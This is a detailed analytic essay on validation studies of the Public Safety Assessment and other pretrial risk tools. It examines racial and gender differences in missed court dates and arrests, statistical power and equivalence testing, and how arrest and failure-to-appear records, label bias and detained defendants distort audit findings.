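Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque, has used the PSA since June 2017, only in felony cases. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (2024) follows a 2021 validation by the University of New Mexico on 10,289 cases. *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), from the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies, lists the 2021 study as having found no bias by race or gender. An earlier review of about 6,000 felony cases found that 82 percent of released people returned to court and 83 percent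 had no new arrest.

That review covers many instruments and concludes that most studies found neither bias nor disparities. Researchers who had concerns recommended adjusting the tool and testing it again rather than dropping it. NAPSA's chart records each study only as a yes or a no, which loses detail in findings like Kentucky's, where the answer depends on the score. Still, the chart includes a 2020 study of the separate instrument used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that found no bias for re-arrest but did find bias by both race and gender for missed court dates.

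The concern with Indiana's IRAS-PAT, unlike with the PSA in Kentucky and Lucas, is how well it ranks defendants by risk. Researchers who tested it in five counties found that it was about equally accurate for men and women and across ages, but that its accuracy differed by race, with only fair accuracy for Black defendants. Individual items also worked differently for Black and white defendants, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between the groups. They cautioned against assuming the same result statewide.

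PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tests the PSA in western South Dakota, with separate regressions by race and by gender for missed court dates and new arrests. JSP's *Validating the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Multnomah County* (2026) tests it in Portland, Oregon.

### Whether Kentucky's gap in missed court dates recurs

Model 3 obscures a crossing like the one in Kentucky, and its odds ratio of 0.94 for Fulton appears to show almost no difference. The next table therefore uses model 4, with odds calculated from the published coefficients.

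| Place | Compared with white people | White people's odds at an FTA score of 1 | White people's odds at an FTA score of 6 | p-value of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Black defendants | 32% lower | 22% higher | below 0.001 |
| Fulton | People of color (98% Black) | 19% lower | 30% higher | 0.017 |
| Thurston | People of color (36% Black) | 19% lower | 15% higher | 0.27 |
| Pierce | People of color (66% Black) | 22% higher | 21% lower | 0.058 |

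The Fulton results resemble Kentucky's. The interaction has a p-value of 0.017, which is fair evidence for a single test whose direction was already predicted from the Kentucky results. DeMichele and colleagues report no difference because they use a threshold of 0.001, which is meant to guard against chance findings among many tests. DeMichele, Silver and colleagues found the same crossing when they compared Black men with white men in Fulton (p = 0.022), but they used largely the same data, so this is not a second confirmation. The gap is modest, with the model's rates at a score of 1 being about 11 percent for people of color and 9 percent for white people.

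Low FTA scores understate Black defendants' risk of missing court in two places outside Kentucky, one in Georgia and the other Lucas County, Ohio. DeMichele and colleagues had suggested that problems with Kentucky's data might partly explain the pattern there. A flaw found only in Kentucky's records could not produce the same pattern in Georgia and Ohio, so the cause is more likely the scale itself or something common to how courts and defendants deal with hearing dates.

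Thurston leans the same way, but with 287 Black people in the sample it can't settle much.

Pierce is the real exception. In the six-group analysis, its apparent racial difference comes mostly from the FTA scale's failure among white women. Each extra FTA point raised their odds of missing court by less than 1 percent, compared with about 19 to 23 percent among white men, Black men and Black women, with no sign of the crossing found in Kentucky. White women make up 30 percent of the white group, so their nearly flat line lowers the white slope and makes the racial difference run in the opposite direction from Kentucky's.

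### Whether any gender difference is stable

Gender differences in missed court dates varied by jurisdiction. In Kentucky, men and women missed court at similar rates at every score. In Fulton, women's odds of missing court were 20 percent lower than men's at the same score. In Pierce and Thurston counties in Washington, women missed court more often than men at low scores. At a score of 1, 29 percent of women and 21 percent of men missed court in Pierce, compared with 13 percent of women and 9 percent of men in Thurston. The score ranked women slightly less accurately than men in both Washington counties and slightly more accurately in Kentucky.

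Results for new arrests are no more consistent. The NCA score overstated women's risk in Fulton, by a meaningful margin at low scores, but predicted new arrests similarly for men and women in Kentucky and Lucas. Pierce's result was in the same direction as Fulton's, with men's odds of a new arrest 13 percent higher than women's at the same score. Thurston showed no difference.

Violent arrests come closest to showing a stable gender pattern. At the same violence score, men had higher odds of a violent arrest than women in Kentucky (by 69 percent) and in all three RTI counties (by 27, 23 and 20 percent). The same pattern was stronger among convicted people assessed with the federal PCRA. The exception is the Lucas study, which found equal rates of violent arrest by gender at each score. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 30 women in the Thurston sample had a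 violent arrest, and a 95 percent interval for that county would run from about 22 percent lower odds for men to about 82 percent higher.

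## What a finding of no significant difference shows

Two comparisons of missed court dates under the PSA found no significant difference. In Kentucky, men's odds of missing court were 0.975 times those of women with the same score, with a 99.9 percent confidence interval of 0.928 to 1.026. In Thurston County, Washington, Black men's odds were 1.093 times those of white men with the same score, with a 95 percent interval of 0.784 to 1.509. The Kentucky interval includes only small differences. At a score where 15 percent of women miss court, the rate for men would be between about 14 and 15.3 percent. The Thurston interval includes equal odds, but it ranges from odds 22 percent lower for Black men to odds 51 percent higher.

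A high p-value can mean that the groups are alike or that the study was too small to tell, because a p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups were really alike. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size when one exists. It depends on that size, the amount of data and the significance threshold. The first premise behind a favourable audit is that it had enough power to detect a difference large enough to matter.

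### The gap a test requires

In Kentucky, the NCA scale ranked men slightly more accurately than women, with an AUC gap of 0.016, and DeMichele and colleagues counted that as a difference because p was below 0.001. On the violence scale, the gap between white and Black defendants was 0.035, more than twice as large, but they did not count it as a difference because p was 0.015. The first comparison had 4,896 new arrests in its smaller group, and the second had 490 violent arrests.

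Hanley and McNeil worked out how these numbers determine the uncertainty of an AUC. Writing about radiologists who rate scans, Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error, the typical amount by which an estimate misses the true value through chance. For an AUC of A, with F failures and S successes, it is:

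SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (F − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (S − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (F × S) }

Q1 is the chance that two randomly chosen failures both outrank one success, and Q2 is the chance that one failure outranks two successes. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A).

For a group of 1,000 released people, 200 of whom fail, an AUC of 0.65 gives Q1 = 0.481, Q2 = 0.512 and A² = 0.4225. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.23, 11.7 and 71.6, which sum to 83.6. Dividing by 200 × 800 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.023. If the other group is the same size and has a similar AUC, the standard error of the difference between the two AUCs is √2 times as large, or about 0.032.

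An observed gap is significant at the 0.001 level only if it is at least 3.29 standard errors, or about 0.106 in this study. DeMichele and colleagues call the 0.043 gap between white and Black defendants on Kentucky's FTA scale large. If the true gap here were that size, the study would report a significant difference about one time in 40.

| Failures and successes in each group | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap with p < 0.001 | Power to detect a gap of 0.043 at p < 0.05 | Power at p < 0.001 |
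|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 200 | 0.065 | 0.213 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 200 and 800 | 0.032 | 0.106 | 26% | 2.5% |
| 800 and 3,200 | 0.016 | 0.053 | 76% | 26% |
| 2,000 and 8,000 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 99% | 82% |

The second row is close to Thurston's sample, which had 804 people of color. About 200 of them missed court if they did so at the county's overall rate. The white group was larger, which raises power a little. The formula tends to overstate the error slightly, so true power may be a bit higher than the table suggests, but the smaller studies would still have too little.

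Hanley and McNeil gave the same warning in radiology, that a small study finding no significant difference may well have missed a real one. They calculated that a study needs 652 diseased and 652 healthy patients for each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.70 and 0.75, even with a lenient one-sided 5 percent test.

By the formula, a racial gap on Kentucky's violence scale would have to be at least about 0.05 to pass the threshold, so even a gap as large as the FTA scale's 0.043 would not have passed.

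### Rare outcomes

Most of the sampling error in an AUC comes from the smaller outcome group, which in pretrial data is nearly always the failures. In the worked example, the 200 failures account for about 86 percent of the variance (the square of the standard error). For violent arrests among Black defendants in Kentucky, the 490 arrests account for about 99 percent of it, so adding ten thousand defendants without an arrest would barely reduce the error. A sample of 164,597 cases can therefore give a precise AUC for a common outcome and a much less precise one for a rare outcome.

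The counts are smallest for women with the violence flag, who had 44 violent arrests, only 8 of them at a score of 6. The published counts and rates imply violent arrest rates of about 2.4 percent for flagged women and 3.2 percent for flagged men. The men's odds are about 1.35 times the women's, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.98 to 1.86. That range is consistent with equal risk, but also with men's odds being 69 percent higher, as they were across the whole violence scale.

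DeMichele and colleagues note that the gap between Black and white defendants' violent arrest rates becomes smaller and statistically insignificant at scores of 5 and 6, which they take to suggest that the higher classifications are more accurate. The gap does narrow in relative terms, but in percentage points it is widest at a score of 6, where 4.7 percent of Black and 3.5 percent of white defendants had a violent arrest. That difference is not significant because it is based on only 36 arrests in one group and 76 in the other.

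### What employment and college tests showed about the method

The 2010 simulations that cast doubt on the regression test come from Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce's *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*. They used total samples of 100 to 1,000 people and varied the share of minority test-takers, the reliability of the scores and several other conditions. When the slopes differed, the standard regression test detected the difference 56 percent of the time on average. The slope differences it estimated averaged only 16 percent of their true size.

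Intercept differences were much easier to detect than slope differences. The intercept test reached 90 percent power when the difference between groups explained 2 percent of the variation in job performance, while the slope test did not reach 80 percent power even when the difference explained 15 percent. This matters for the PSA because DeMichele and colleagues treat slope differences as more serious, and so rely most on the test that is more likely to miss a real difference.

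A study with a large total sample can still have low power if one group is small. Aguinis and colleagues re-examined a study by Rotundo and Sackett of 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers, which had found no slope difference. Comparing groups of these sizes has roughly the same power as comparing two groups of about 2,260 each, the harmonic mean of the two sizes. The correlation between test score and performance was 0.15 for white workers and 0.10 for Black workers, and Aguinis and colleagues put the power to detect a difference that size at 0.101. With 6,296 Black workers and a difference in correlation of only 0.01, the power was 0.051.

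These two figures deserve some scepticism. Aguinis and colleagues computed power for the differences the study had observed, which adds little to the p-value. A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate will also have power near 5 percent against any difference near zero. The calculation is more useful for a difference chosen because it would matter. Aguinis and colleagues do argue that small differences matter in hiring. They estimate that using one regression line for everyone would have led an employer to wrongly reject about 250 of the 1,212 Black workers.

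In the simulations, when no intercept difference existed, the significance test still reported one 9 percent of the time on average, instead of the intended 5. Random error in the scores causes these false alarms. Among people with the same high score, those from the group with the lower average are more likely to have scored above their true ability by luck, so they do worse later, and the scores appear to favour them. The false alarm rate rises with sample size. With a reliability of 0.80, groups one standard deviation apart and a minority share of 20 percent, it is 11.7 percent for 250 people and 45.8 percent for 1,500.

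A pretrial court should not dismiss an intercept difference just because random error in the scores could produce it. Judges act on the recorded score, errors included, so if people with the same recorded score fail at different rates, the difference affects those people. Random error also can't explain every result in Kentucky. It would make the group with the higher average score fail more often at each score, but Black defendants had higher average NCA scores and fewer new arrests than white defendants with the same score.

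The 2010 paper started a long exchange. Mattern and Patterson (2013) replied in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, using real data instead of simulations. According to Aguinis and Culpepper, the two worked for the College Board, which runs the SAT, and used records of more than 475,000 students. They again found that the test predicted higher grades for Black students than those students earned. For Hispanic job applicants, a 2020 analysis by Berry and others found that ability tests often gave predictions that were too low, while a 2023 analysis by Sackett, Zhang and Berry found that the predictions were too high. Part of that dispute is about how to correct for the fact that employers had already screened the people in the data.

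Aguinis and Culpepper propose comparing regression models by how well they predict people who were not in the data used to fit them. A common shortcut is to choose the model with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of 2 for each extra term. Under this rule, a group term stays in the model if its likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 2 (p below about 0.16), whereas DeMichele and colleagues required the statistic to exceed 10.83. The AIC would therefore keep Fulton County's slope difference by race for missed court dates (p = 0.017). The method removes the presumption that the groups are alike, but in a sample as large as Kentucky's it would also keep differences too small to matter to a judge.

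### The case for a strict threshold

At the usual 0.05 threshold, five of Kentucky's six AUC gaps would have been significant, including gaps of 0.012 and 0.013 that no court would notice. Large audits also run many tests. Kentucky's ran 18, comparing AUCs, intercepts and slopes for three outcomes, by race and by gender. If no differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 60 percent at the 0.05 level and under 2 percent at 0.001.

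Both arguments are sound, but they support choosing a threshold to suit each study. DeMichele and colleagues cite as precedent an audit of the federal PCRA across age groups, which used the same threshold with 7,350 people. DeMichele, Silver and colleagues then used it in their three-county study, where one group was 39 Hispanic women. For violent arrests, the 95 percent interval for that group's slope term ran from 0.125 to 3.113. With each added point on the violence scale, these women's odds of a violent arrest could have been four fifths lower or five times as high.

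They nevertheless cite the "lack of evidence of differential validity or prediction across so many tests" as support for using pretrial scales. Many null results are good evidence that there is no difference only if the tests had a fair chance of detecting one.

In the county report, white people in Fulton had significantly lower odds of a violent arrest than people of color with the same violence score. The three-county study split largely the same people by both race and gender. Black men's odds were 40 percent higher than white men's at the same score, with a 95 percent interval from 16 to 71 percent higher. The table gives p as .001 without marking it as significant, although the interval implies a value nearer 0.0006. The text says that group effects "were not observed" once the model included the score.

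Results that each miss the significance threshold can also pass it when combined. White women's slope on the FTA scale was flatter than white men's by a factor of 0.848 per point in Pierce County (p = 0.003) and 0.838 in Thurston (p = 0.011). Neither difference met the threshold, but combining the two estimates, weighted by their precision, gives 0.844 with p of about 0.0001, which would. That result overstates the evidence, because the two counties were picked after seeing the results. Including Fulton, where the factor was 1.051, gives a combined estimate of 0.89 with p of about 0.002. The FTA scale may still rank white women poorly in some places, even though the difference was not significant in any of the three counties.

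Choosing a significance threshold is a policy decision as well as a statistical one. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real differences between groups easier to miss. A false alarm leads to another study or a revised scale, while a missed difference leaves a court using a score that misstates the risk of one group.

### Testing for a difference small enough to ignore

The simplest remedy is to report an interval for the gap and compare it with a margin, the largest difference the court is willing to ignore. An equivalence test assumes that the gap is larger than the margin, where the usual test assumes no gap, and concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the data rule that out. With a 5 percent error rate, this happens when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. A non-inferiority test checks only one side, for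 instance that the scale's AUC for Black defendants is not below its AUC for white defendants by more than the margin. Standard software can run both tests on AUCs. NCSS's *Comparing Two ROC Curves*, a manual for one statistics package, covers them for two independent groups.

The next table applies the method to Kentucky. The intervals use the Hanley and McNeil formula with the published counts. The margin of 0.03, half the width of the "good" band for AUCs, is only an illustration.

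| Scale and groups | AUC gap | Published p | 90% interval | Compared with a margin of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court, white above Black | 0.043 | <0.001 | 0.034 to 0.052 | Larger |
| New arrest, Black above white | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.002 to 0.022 | Smaller |
| Violent arrest, white above Black | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.009 to 0.061 | Undecided |
| Missed court, women above men | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.006 to 0.020 | Smaller |
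| New arrest, men above women | 0.016 | <0.001 | 0.007 to 0.025 | Smaller |
| Violent arrest, women above men | 0.003 | 0.898 | −0.027 to 0.033 | Undecided |

DeMichele and colleagues counted two gaps as significant. One of them, the NCA gap between men and women, is small enough to ignore by this standard. They did not count the violence gap between Black and white defendants as significant, but it could be twice the margin. Men and women had almost identical AUCs for violent arrests, but there were too few arrests of women to establish that the scale ranks both equally well. The intervals should be slightly wider than shown because some people appear in the data more than once.

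Researchers can do the same for the failure rates at each score, which matter more to a judge. A calibration plot shows each group's observed rate at each score, with its interval, and doesn't force the rates onto a straight line as the regression does. A natural margin is the step in the failure rate between neighbouring scores. If one group's rate is higher than another's by that much, a 1 in the first group means the same risk as a 2 in the second. The smallest step on Kentucky's FTA scale is 2.2 percentage points, so a margin of 2 points is reasonable. By that standard, Black and white defendants' rates of missing court were equivalent at scores of 3, 4 and 5. At a score of 1 the gap was larger than the margin, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.6 points. The results at scores of 2 and 6 were inconclusive.

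Analysts have to set the margin before seeing the results, since anyone who knows the gap can always choose a margin wide enough to include it.

Showing equivalence also takes a large sample. With 200 failures and 800 successes in each group, the 90 percent interval extends 0.053 on either side of the estimated gap, so even two identical estimated AUCs would not establish equality within 0.05. To have an 80 percent chance of showing equality within 0.03 when the true AUCs are equal, a study needs about 2,000 failures and 8,000 successes in each group. None of RTI's three county samples had that many white people, so for most counties the accurate conclusion would be that the data are too limited to determine whether the instrument ranks both groups equally well.

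## Missed court dates and arrests as measures of failure

A sample large enough to show that two groups fail at the same rate shows this only for the failures that courts and police recorded. A favourable audit therefore also requires those records to match what the court cares about, which is whether people return and whether they endanger anyone in the meantime. A court sees every absence from its hearings but chooses which ones to record as failures, and police never learn of most violent crimes.

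### What a court records as a missed date

States define failure to appear differently. According to the R Street Institute's *Addressing Court No-Shows Effectively*, Mississippi and South Dakota count anyone who is not in court on time, even someone who arrives later that day. Georgia, Nebraska and Oklahoma allow a grace period or excuse people who come in within a set number of days. Some courts count by case, others by defendant or by missed hearing. If 15 of 100 defendants miss a total of 20 of the group's 400 hearings, the rate is 15 percent by defendant but 5 percent by hearing. The institute lists rates from about 13 percent in 22 Illinois counties to 67 percent in Texas state courts, and differences in counting could account for much of that range.

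The PSA counts a missed hearing only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, so the outcome depends partly on the judge. *Court Nonappearance and New Case Filings* (Kennedy, Blair and Wosje, 2022, National Institute of Corrections) reports that a warrant is the usual test of a failure to appear, but that some judges issue one immediately, some wait until the end of the day's session, and others give people time to come in. In 2020 Michigan created a 48-hour grace period for many people who miss court for the first time. A county that adopted such a rule would record fewer failures even if attendance stayed the same, and failure rates from an earlier validation would be too high.

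Unequal leniency could also create a gap between groups in recorded failure rates. Suppose 20 percent of each group miss a hearing, and judges issue warrants for half of the absences in one group and 70 percent in the other. The recorded rates are then 10 and 14 percent. In Kentucky, Black defendants with an FTA score of 1 had a recorded rate of 11.4 percent, against 6.7 percent for white defendants. Judges may be most willing to excuse a first absence, and nobody with a score of 1 has an earlier missed date on record. If judges excused first absences more often for white defendants, a gap would appear at the bottom of the scale, as it did in Kentucky. Recorded failures alone aren't enough to test this explanation, because they leave out excused absences.

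### Why people miss court

A court may restrict someone's release because they might not return, but most people who miss a hearing do come back. Kennedy and colleagues cite a study of large urban counties in which only 3 percent of felony defendants who missed court were still fugitives a year after the warrant. They would record "abscondence" only when a person makes no attempt to resolve the missed date. The PSA's outcome combines abscondence with other missed dates, so a judge who reads a high failure-to-appear score as a sign of flight is misreading it.

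People usually miss court for more ordinary reasons than deliberate evasion. *Failure to Appear in Court* (Currin, 2026), a review for Dane County, Wisconsin, summarises research in Jefferson County, Kentucky, and Salt Lake County, Utah, where people mainly did not know about the date, had no transport or did not understand the process. In San Francisco, unstable housing was a key predictor. Safety and Justice Challenge's *Understanding and Reframing an Individual's Failure to Appear in Court* describes interviews with 50 people in Lake County, Illinois, about such barriers. Most of them were in jail on a bench warrant (a judge's order to arrest someone, here for missing court). Interviews like these leave out people who fled successfully, so they probably understate deliberate evasion.

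Experiments with reminders give stronger evidence that people miss court for reasons other than flight, since a text message should do little to bring back someone who is hiding. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Underuse Court Date Reminders* (2025) cites a review in which reminders improved attendance in 11 of 12 studies and cut missed dates by 11 to 61 percent.

The PSA has no factor for transport, housing or a working phone. If those barriers are more common in one group, its members will miss court at a different rate from other people with the same score. The UNC School of Government's *NC Court Appearance Project Report* (2022) found that Black people in North Carolina accounted for 40 percent of criminal cases but 49 percent of missed appearances, or about 1.4 times as many per case as everyone else. Most of the state's missed appearances were in traffic cases, so the figure is only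 a rough guide to people scored with the PSA.

### Time at risk

Time at risk is the period during which a person can fail. For missed court dates, the number of hearings matters as much as the number of days. If everyone has a 5 percent chance of missing any one hearing, and absences are independent, the chance of at least one absence is 14 percent over three hearings (1 − 0.95³) and 23 percent over five. A group whose cases take five hearings would then have about 76 percent higher odds of a recorded failure than a group whose cases take three, although members of both groups are equally likely to attend each hearing.

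An audit would report that as an intercept difference, which is correct in the sense that people in the second group are more likely to miss a date before their cases end. But the court's calendar causes the gap, and holding fewer hearings would reduce it. In practice, some people miss repeatedly while others never do, so the rate rises more slowly with each hearing than in this example.

In North Carolina, the UNC researchers found that people missed court twice as often in non-traffic misdemeanour cases that took six months as in those that took three. Missed hearings must account for some of that difference, because they prolong cases. Other people's absences prolong cases too, and each postponement gives the defendant another date to miss. *Systemic Failure to Appear in Court* (Graef and colleagues, 2024) reports that an essential witness or private lawyer missed at least one hearing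 in 53 percent of Philadelphia cases between 2010 and 2020, while defendants did so in 19 percent. In *Identifying and Addressing the Real Barriers to Appearing in Court*, the behavioural-science nonprofit ideas42 advised Harris County, Texas, to require defendants only at arraignment and at hearings that could decide the case. Pierce County's officials also blamed their high rates of missed court dates on the number of required appearances.

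Someone free for a year has more time to be arrested than someone free for a month, and someone with more hearings has more chances to miss one. The regressions in the PSA audits contain only the group, the score and their product, so they don't adjust for either difference. When Skeem and Lowenkamp adjusted for length of follow-up in their analysis of the federal PCRA, a slope difference that had just missed their threshold for significance met it.

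### From an offence to an arrest

A missed court date can itself lead to an arrest. Kentucky law requires officers to arrest anyone they find to have an outstanding bench warrant (Data Collaborative for Justice, 2020). Nationally, about 13 percent of jail bookings involve a missed court date, and about half of those involve nothing else (Prison Policy Initiative, *How many jail stays are due to missed court dates?*). All but three states make missing court a crime. Unless analysts separate these arrests from arrests for other conduct, a single missed hearing can count as a failure on both the appearance and arrest scales. In McLean County, Greiner and colleagues counted any new arrest on a charge that could bring incarceration, a definition that, as worded, could include a charge of failing to appear.

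Most offences never lead to an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites survey estimates that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. In the paper's own data, about half of the assaults known to police led to an arrest. Together, those figures would mean an arrest for roughly one assault in five.

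Records also miss some arrests. The McLean audit used only county records, so arrests in other counties did not count. If members of one group are more often arrested elsewhere, their failure rate will look too low. Kennedy and colleagues would replace arrests with new cases that prosecutors file. This excludes arrests that prosecutors think too weak to pursue, but it still misses offences that nobody reported.

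### Equal arrest rates, unequal reoffending

Suppose an audit finds that police arrested 10 percent of the people with a certain score in each of two groups, A and B. If each person who reoffends does so once, the reoffending rate is the arrest rate divided by the share of offences that lead to an arrest.

| Assumed enforcement | Offences leading to arrest, A and B | Arrested, A and B | Reoffended, A and B |
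|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier in A | 50%, 40% | 10%, 10% | 20%, 25% |
| Equal | 50%, 50% | 10%, 10% | 20%, 20% |
| Heavier in B | 40%, 50% | 10%, 10% | 25%, 20% |

The audit's data are the same in every row, so they can't show which row is true. In the first row, a judge who relies on equal arrest rates underestimates group B's risk relative to group A's, and in the last row the judge overestimates it. The distortion comes from unequal enforcement, since the middle row shows that low enforcement alone doesn't distort the comparison.

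The problem affects the whole regression. If arrest rates at low, medium and high scores are 5, 10 and 20 percent in both groups, the regression shows no difference in intercept or slope. Under the first row's assumption, group A's reoffending rates are 10, 20 and 40 percent and group B's are 12.5, 25 and 50 percent. Group B's odds of reoffending are then 29 percent higher at low scores and 50 percent higher at high scores, so the groups differ in both intercept and slope.

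Unequal enforcement can also make two groups appear to reoffend at different rates when they don't. If 20 percent of each group reoffends and police catch 50 percent of reoffenders in one group and 40 percent in the other, the arrest rates are 10 and 8 percent, and a large audit would show differential prediction. The relative gap is smaller when people reoffend more than once. With two offences each, their chances of at least one arrest are 75 and 64 percent, compared with 50 and 40 percent for a single offence.

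The same assumptions affect Kentucky's two arrest results very differently. The next table shows the results of applying them to people with a score of 3 on each scale, with Black defendants' rate first.

| Outcome | Recorded rate, Black and white | Reoffending if police catch 50% of Black and 40% of white reoffenders | Reoffending if police catch 40% of Black and 50% of white reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|
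| Any new arrest | 8.9%, 11.4% | 17.8%, 28.5% | 22.3%, 22.8% |
| Violent arrest | 1.8%, 1.1% | 3.6%, 2.8% | 4.5%, 2.2% |

The gap in new arrests either grows to more than 10 percentage points or almost disappears. The gap in violent arrests changes size but not direction. It would disappear only if police arrested Black violent offenders about 1.6 times as often as white ones.

### Whether violent arrests are a fairer measure

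Defenders of risk scales often rely on violent arrests, as Skeem and Lowenkamp did, arguing that officers have limited discretion over these arrests and that the arrests match victim surveys. Fogliato and colleagues note another argument for this measure, which is that several studies found that police arrest Black violent offenders less often than white ones.

One study tested whether violent arrests are a fair measure by examining about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states, including Kentucky, recorded from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of incidents with a white offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender.

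| Offence | Arrests, white offenders | Arrests, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Across Tennessee, the arrest rate was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders than for Black offenders, and location explains much of the difference. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89 percent of offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest and 57 percent of offenders were Black. Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates within each city, but Memphis accounted for half of the state's incidents with Black offenders and only 5 percent of those with white offenders. A statewide audit that compares defendants by race could reflect the same kind of difference between cities.

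Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and that people who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. In their regressions controlling for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed size, and sometimes direction, depending on which incidents they examined. They conclude that arrest is not a racially unbiased measure, even for violence.

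For Kentucky, their data make it unlikely that heavier enforcement against Black offenders produced the gap in violent arrests. They found that enforcement was lighter against Black offenders overall and differed little by race within cities. If anything, the PSA's violence scale may understate Black defendants' relative risk by more than the audit reported. This inference is limited because the data cover only crimes that police knew about. Black victims tend to report incidents more often, and because most violence is between people of the same race, this would raise the share of Black offenders whom police can arrest.

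Violent arrests are arguably the best measure of real behaviour, but they are also rare, so most audits have the least power to find a difference when they use this outcome.

### Drug offences and criminal records

The pattern is different for crimes that police find by looking for them. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. Most new arrests in Kentucky were for nonviolent offences, so the new-arrest scale may overstate Black defendants' risk by more than the audit found.

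Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much this affects scores. They used arrest records from Harris County, Texas, to calculate the PSA's new-arrest and violence scores and scores on two other instruments. Among people matched on age, sex and arrest record, Black people scored higher than white people by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of the scale's range.

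They then estimated undetected offences by dividing each group's arrests by its arrest rate, as in the example above, using rates from national surveys of drug use and crime victims. When they matched people on estimated offences instead, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 percent of the range, or about a quarter to half a point on a scale from 1 to 6. The result depends on applying national arrest rates to one county and on assumptions about who committed the undetected crimes. It also concerns the records used to calculate a score, whereas an audit's outcome is the arrests that come afterward.

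### When better prediction of arrests is worse prediction of crime

Label bias is systematic error in a recorded outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that label bias can make a scale worse at predicting crime while the scale's measured accuracy improves.

If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, and so may be less likely to reoffend but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the scale then improves its prediction of arrests but worsens its prediction of crime. In general, adding a factor worsens the prediction of crime if, among people who are alike on the other factors, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the predicted rate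 changes linearly with the factor. Extra information still helps if the error in the records is purely random.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large county and simulated reoffending, because no file records it. A model with age and past arrests predicted the simulated crimes better than one that also included neighbourhood when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere. The larger model did better when they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Both assumptions were compatible with the same arrest data.

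Health records included a real outcome against which to check predictions. A model trained to predict patients' medical costs found fewer of the sickest patients when it used past costs and demographics along with current health than when it used current health alone.

The PSA already leaves out neighbourhood, but the result matters for proposals to add race or gender to close the gaps that audits find. In an audit based on arrests, such a change would look like an improvement even if it made predictions of crime worse. Small errors in arrest records can matter too. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) cites a 2020 study by Fogliato and others in which misclassifying 4 to 7 percent of arrests was enough to produce significant bias against Black defendants in COMPAS.

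### Convictions, and what judges see

Another defence of the PSA is only partly right. It holds that the instrument scores convictions, not arrests, so weak arrests that end in dismissal add nothing lasting to a person's score. Convictions and the sentences that follow them supply at most 6 of the 13 new-arrest points and 1 of the 7 FTA points. A pending charge adds 3 points on the new-arrest scale before any court has decided it, and most FTA points come from earlier missed dates. Convictions also begin with arrests, and detention before trial makes a conviction more likely.

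Scoring prior convictions instead of prior arrests doesn't correct bias in the outcome, which is still an arrest. Bias that affects both the record and the outcome can make a scale look more accurate. If a court issues warrants more readily for some people than for others, those people will have higher failure-to-appear (FTA) scores and more recorded failures, so the score will appear to predict well.

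Defenders of a scale can also reply that judges without one rely on the same records. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that judges will estimate risk in any case, and a judge who sees three convictions may give them as much weight as the PSA does. That is a good reason not to reject a scale merely because its records are flawed, but the flaws remain. A judge can also ask about the circumstances of an old conviction, while the scale always gives it the same points.

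It is hard to establish whether judges correct for biased records. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues treated true pretrial failure as unobserved in 1,990 cases from Prince William County, Virginia, and estimated that judges there wrongly detained 39.7 percent of white and 51.4 percent of Black defendants. If these estimates are right, the judges were not correcting for the bias. But the data included no missed dates or new arrests after the first one, so the estimates depend on a statistical model used to infer failure from the defendants' characteristics, the instrument's recommendations and the judges' own decisions.

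## Defendants held in jail, whose outcomes are never seen

Defendants who stay in jail until their cases end have no outcome to record, while court and police records may misstate what released defendants did. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the usual term for this missing data problem, selective labels, which means that earlier decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe. Every failure rate in the Kentucky re-validation leaves out the 31.5 percent of cases in which the defendant stayed in jail, but judges read scores for everyone before deciding whom to release.

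### Worst-case bounds for Kentucky

DeMichele and colleagues count 24,293 missed court dates among 164,597 released cases, a rate of 14.8 percent. If none of the 75,662 detained defendants would have missed court, the rate for all 240,259 cases would be 24,293 / 240,259, or 10.1 percent. If all of them would have missed court, the rate would be (24,293 + 75,662) / 240,259, or 41.6 percent. The same calculation gives a range of 7.3 to 38.8 percent for new arrests and 0.8 to 32.3 percent for violent arrests.

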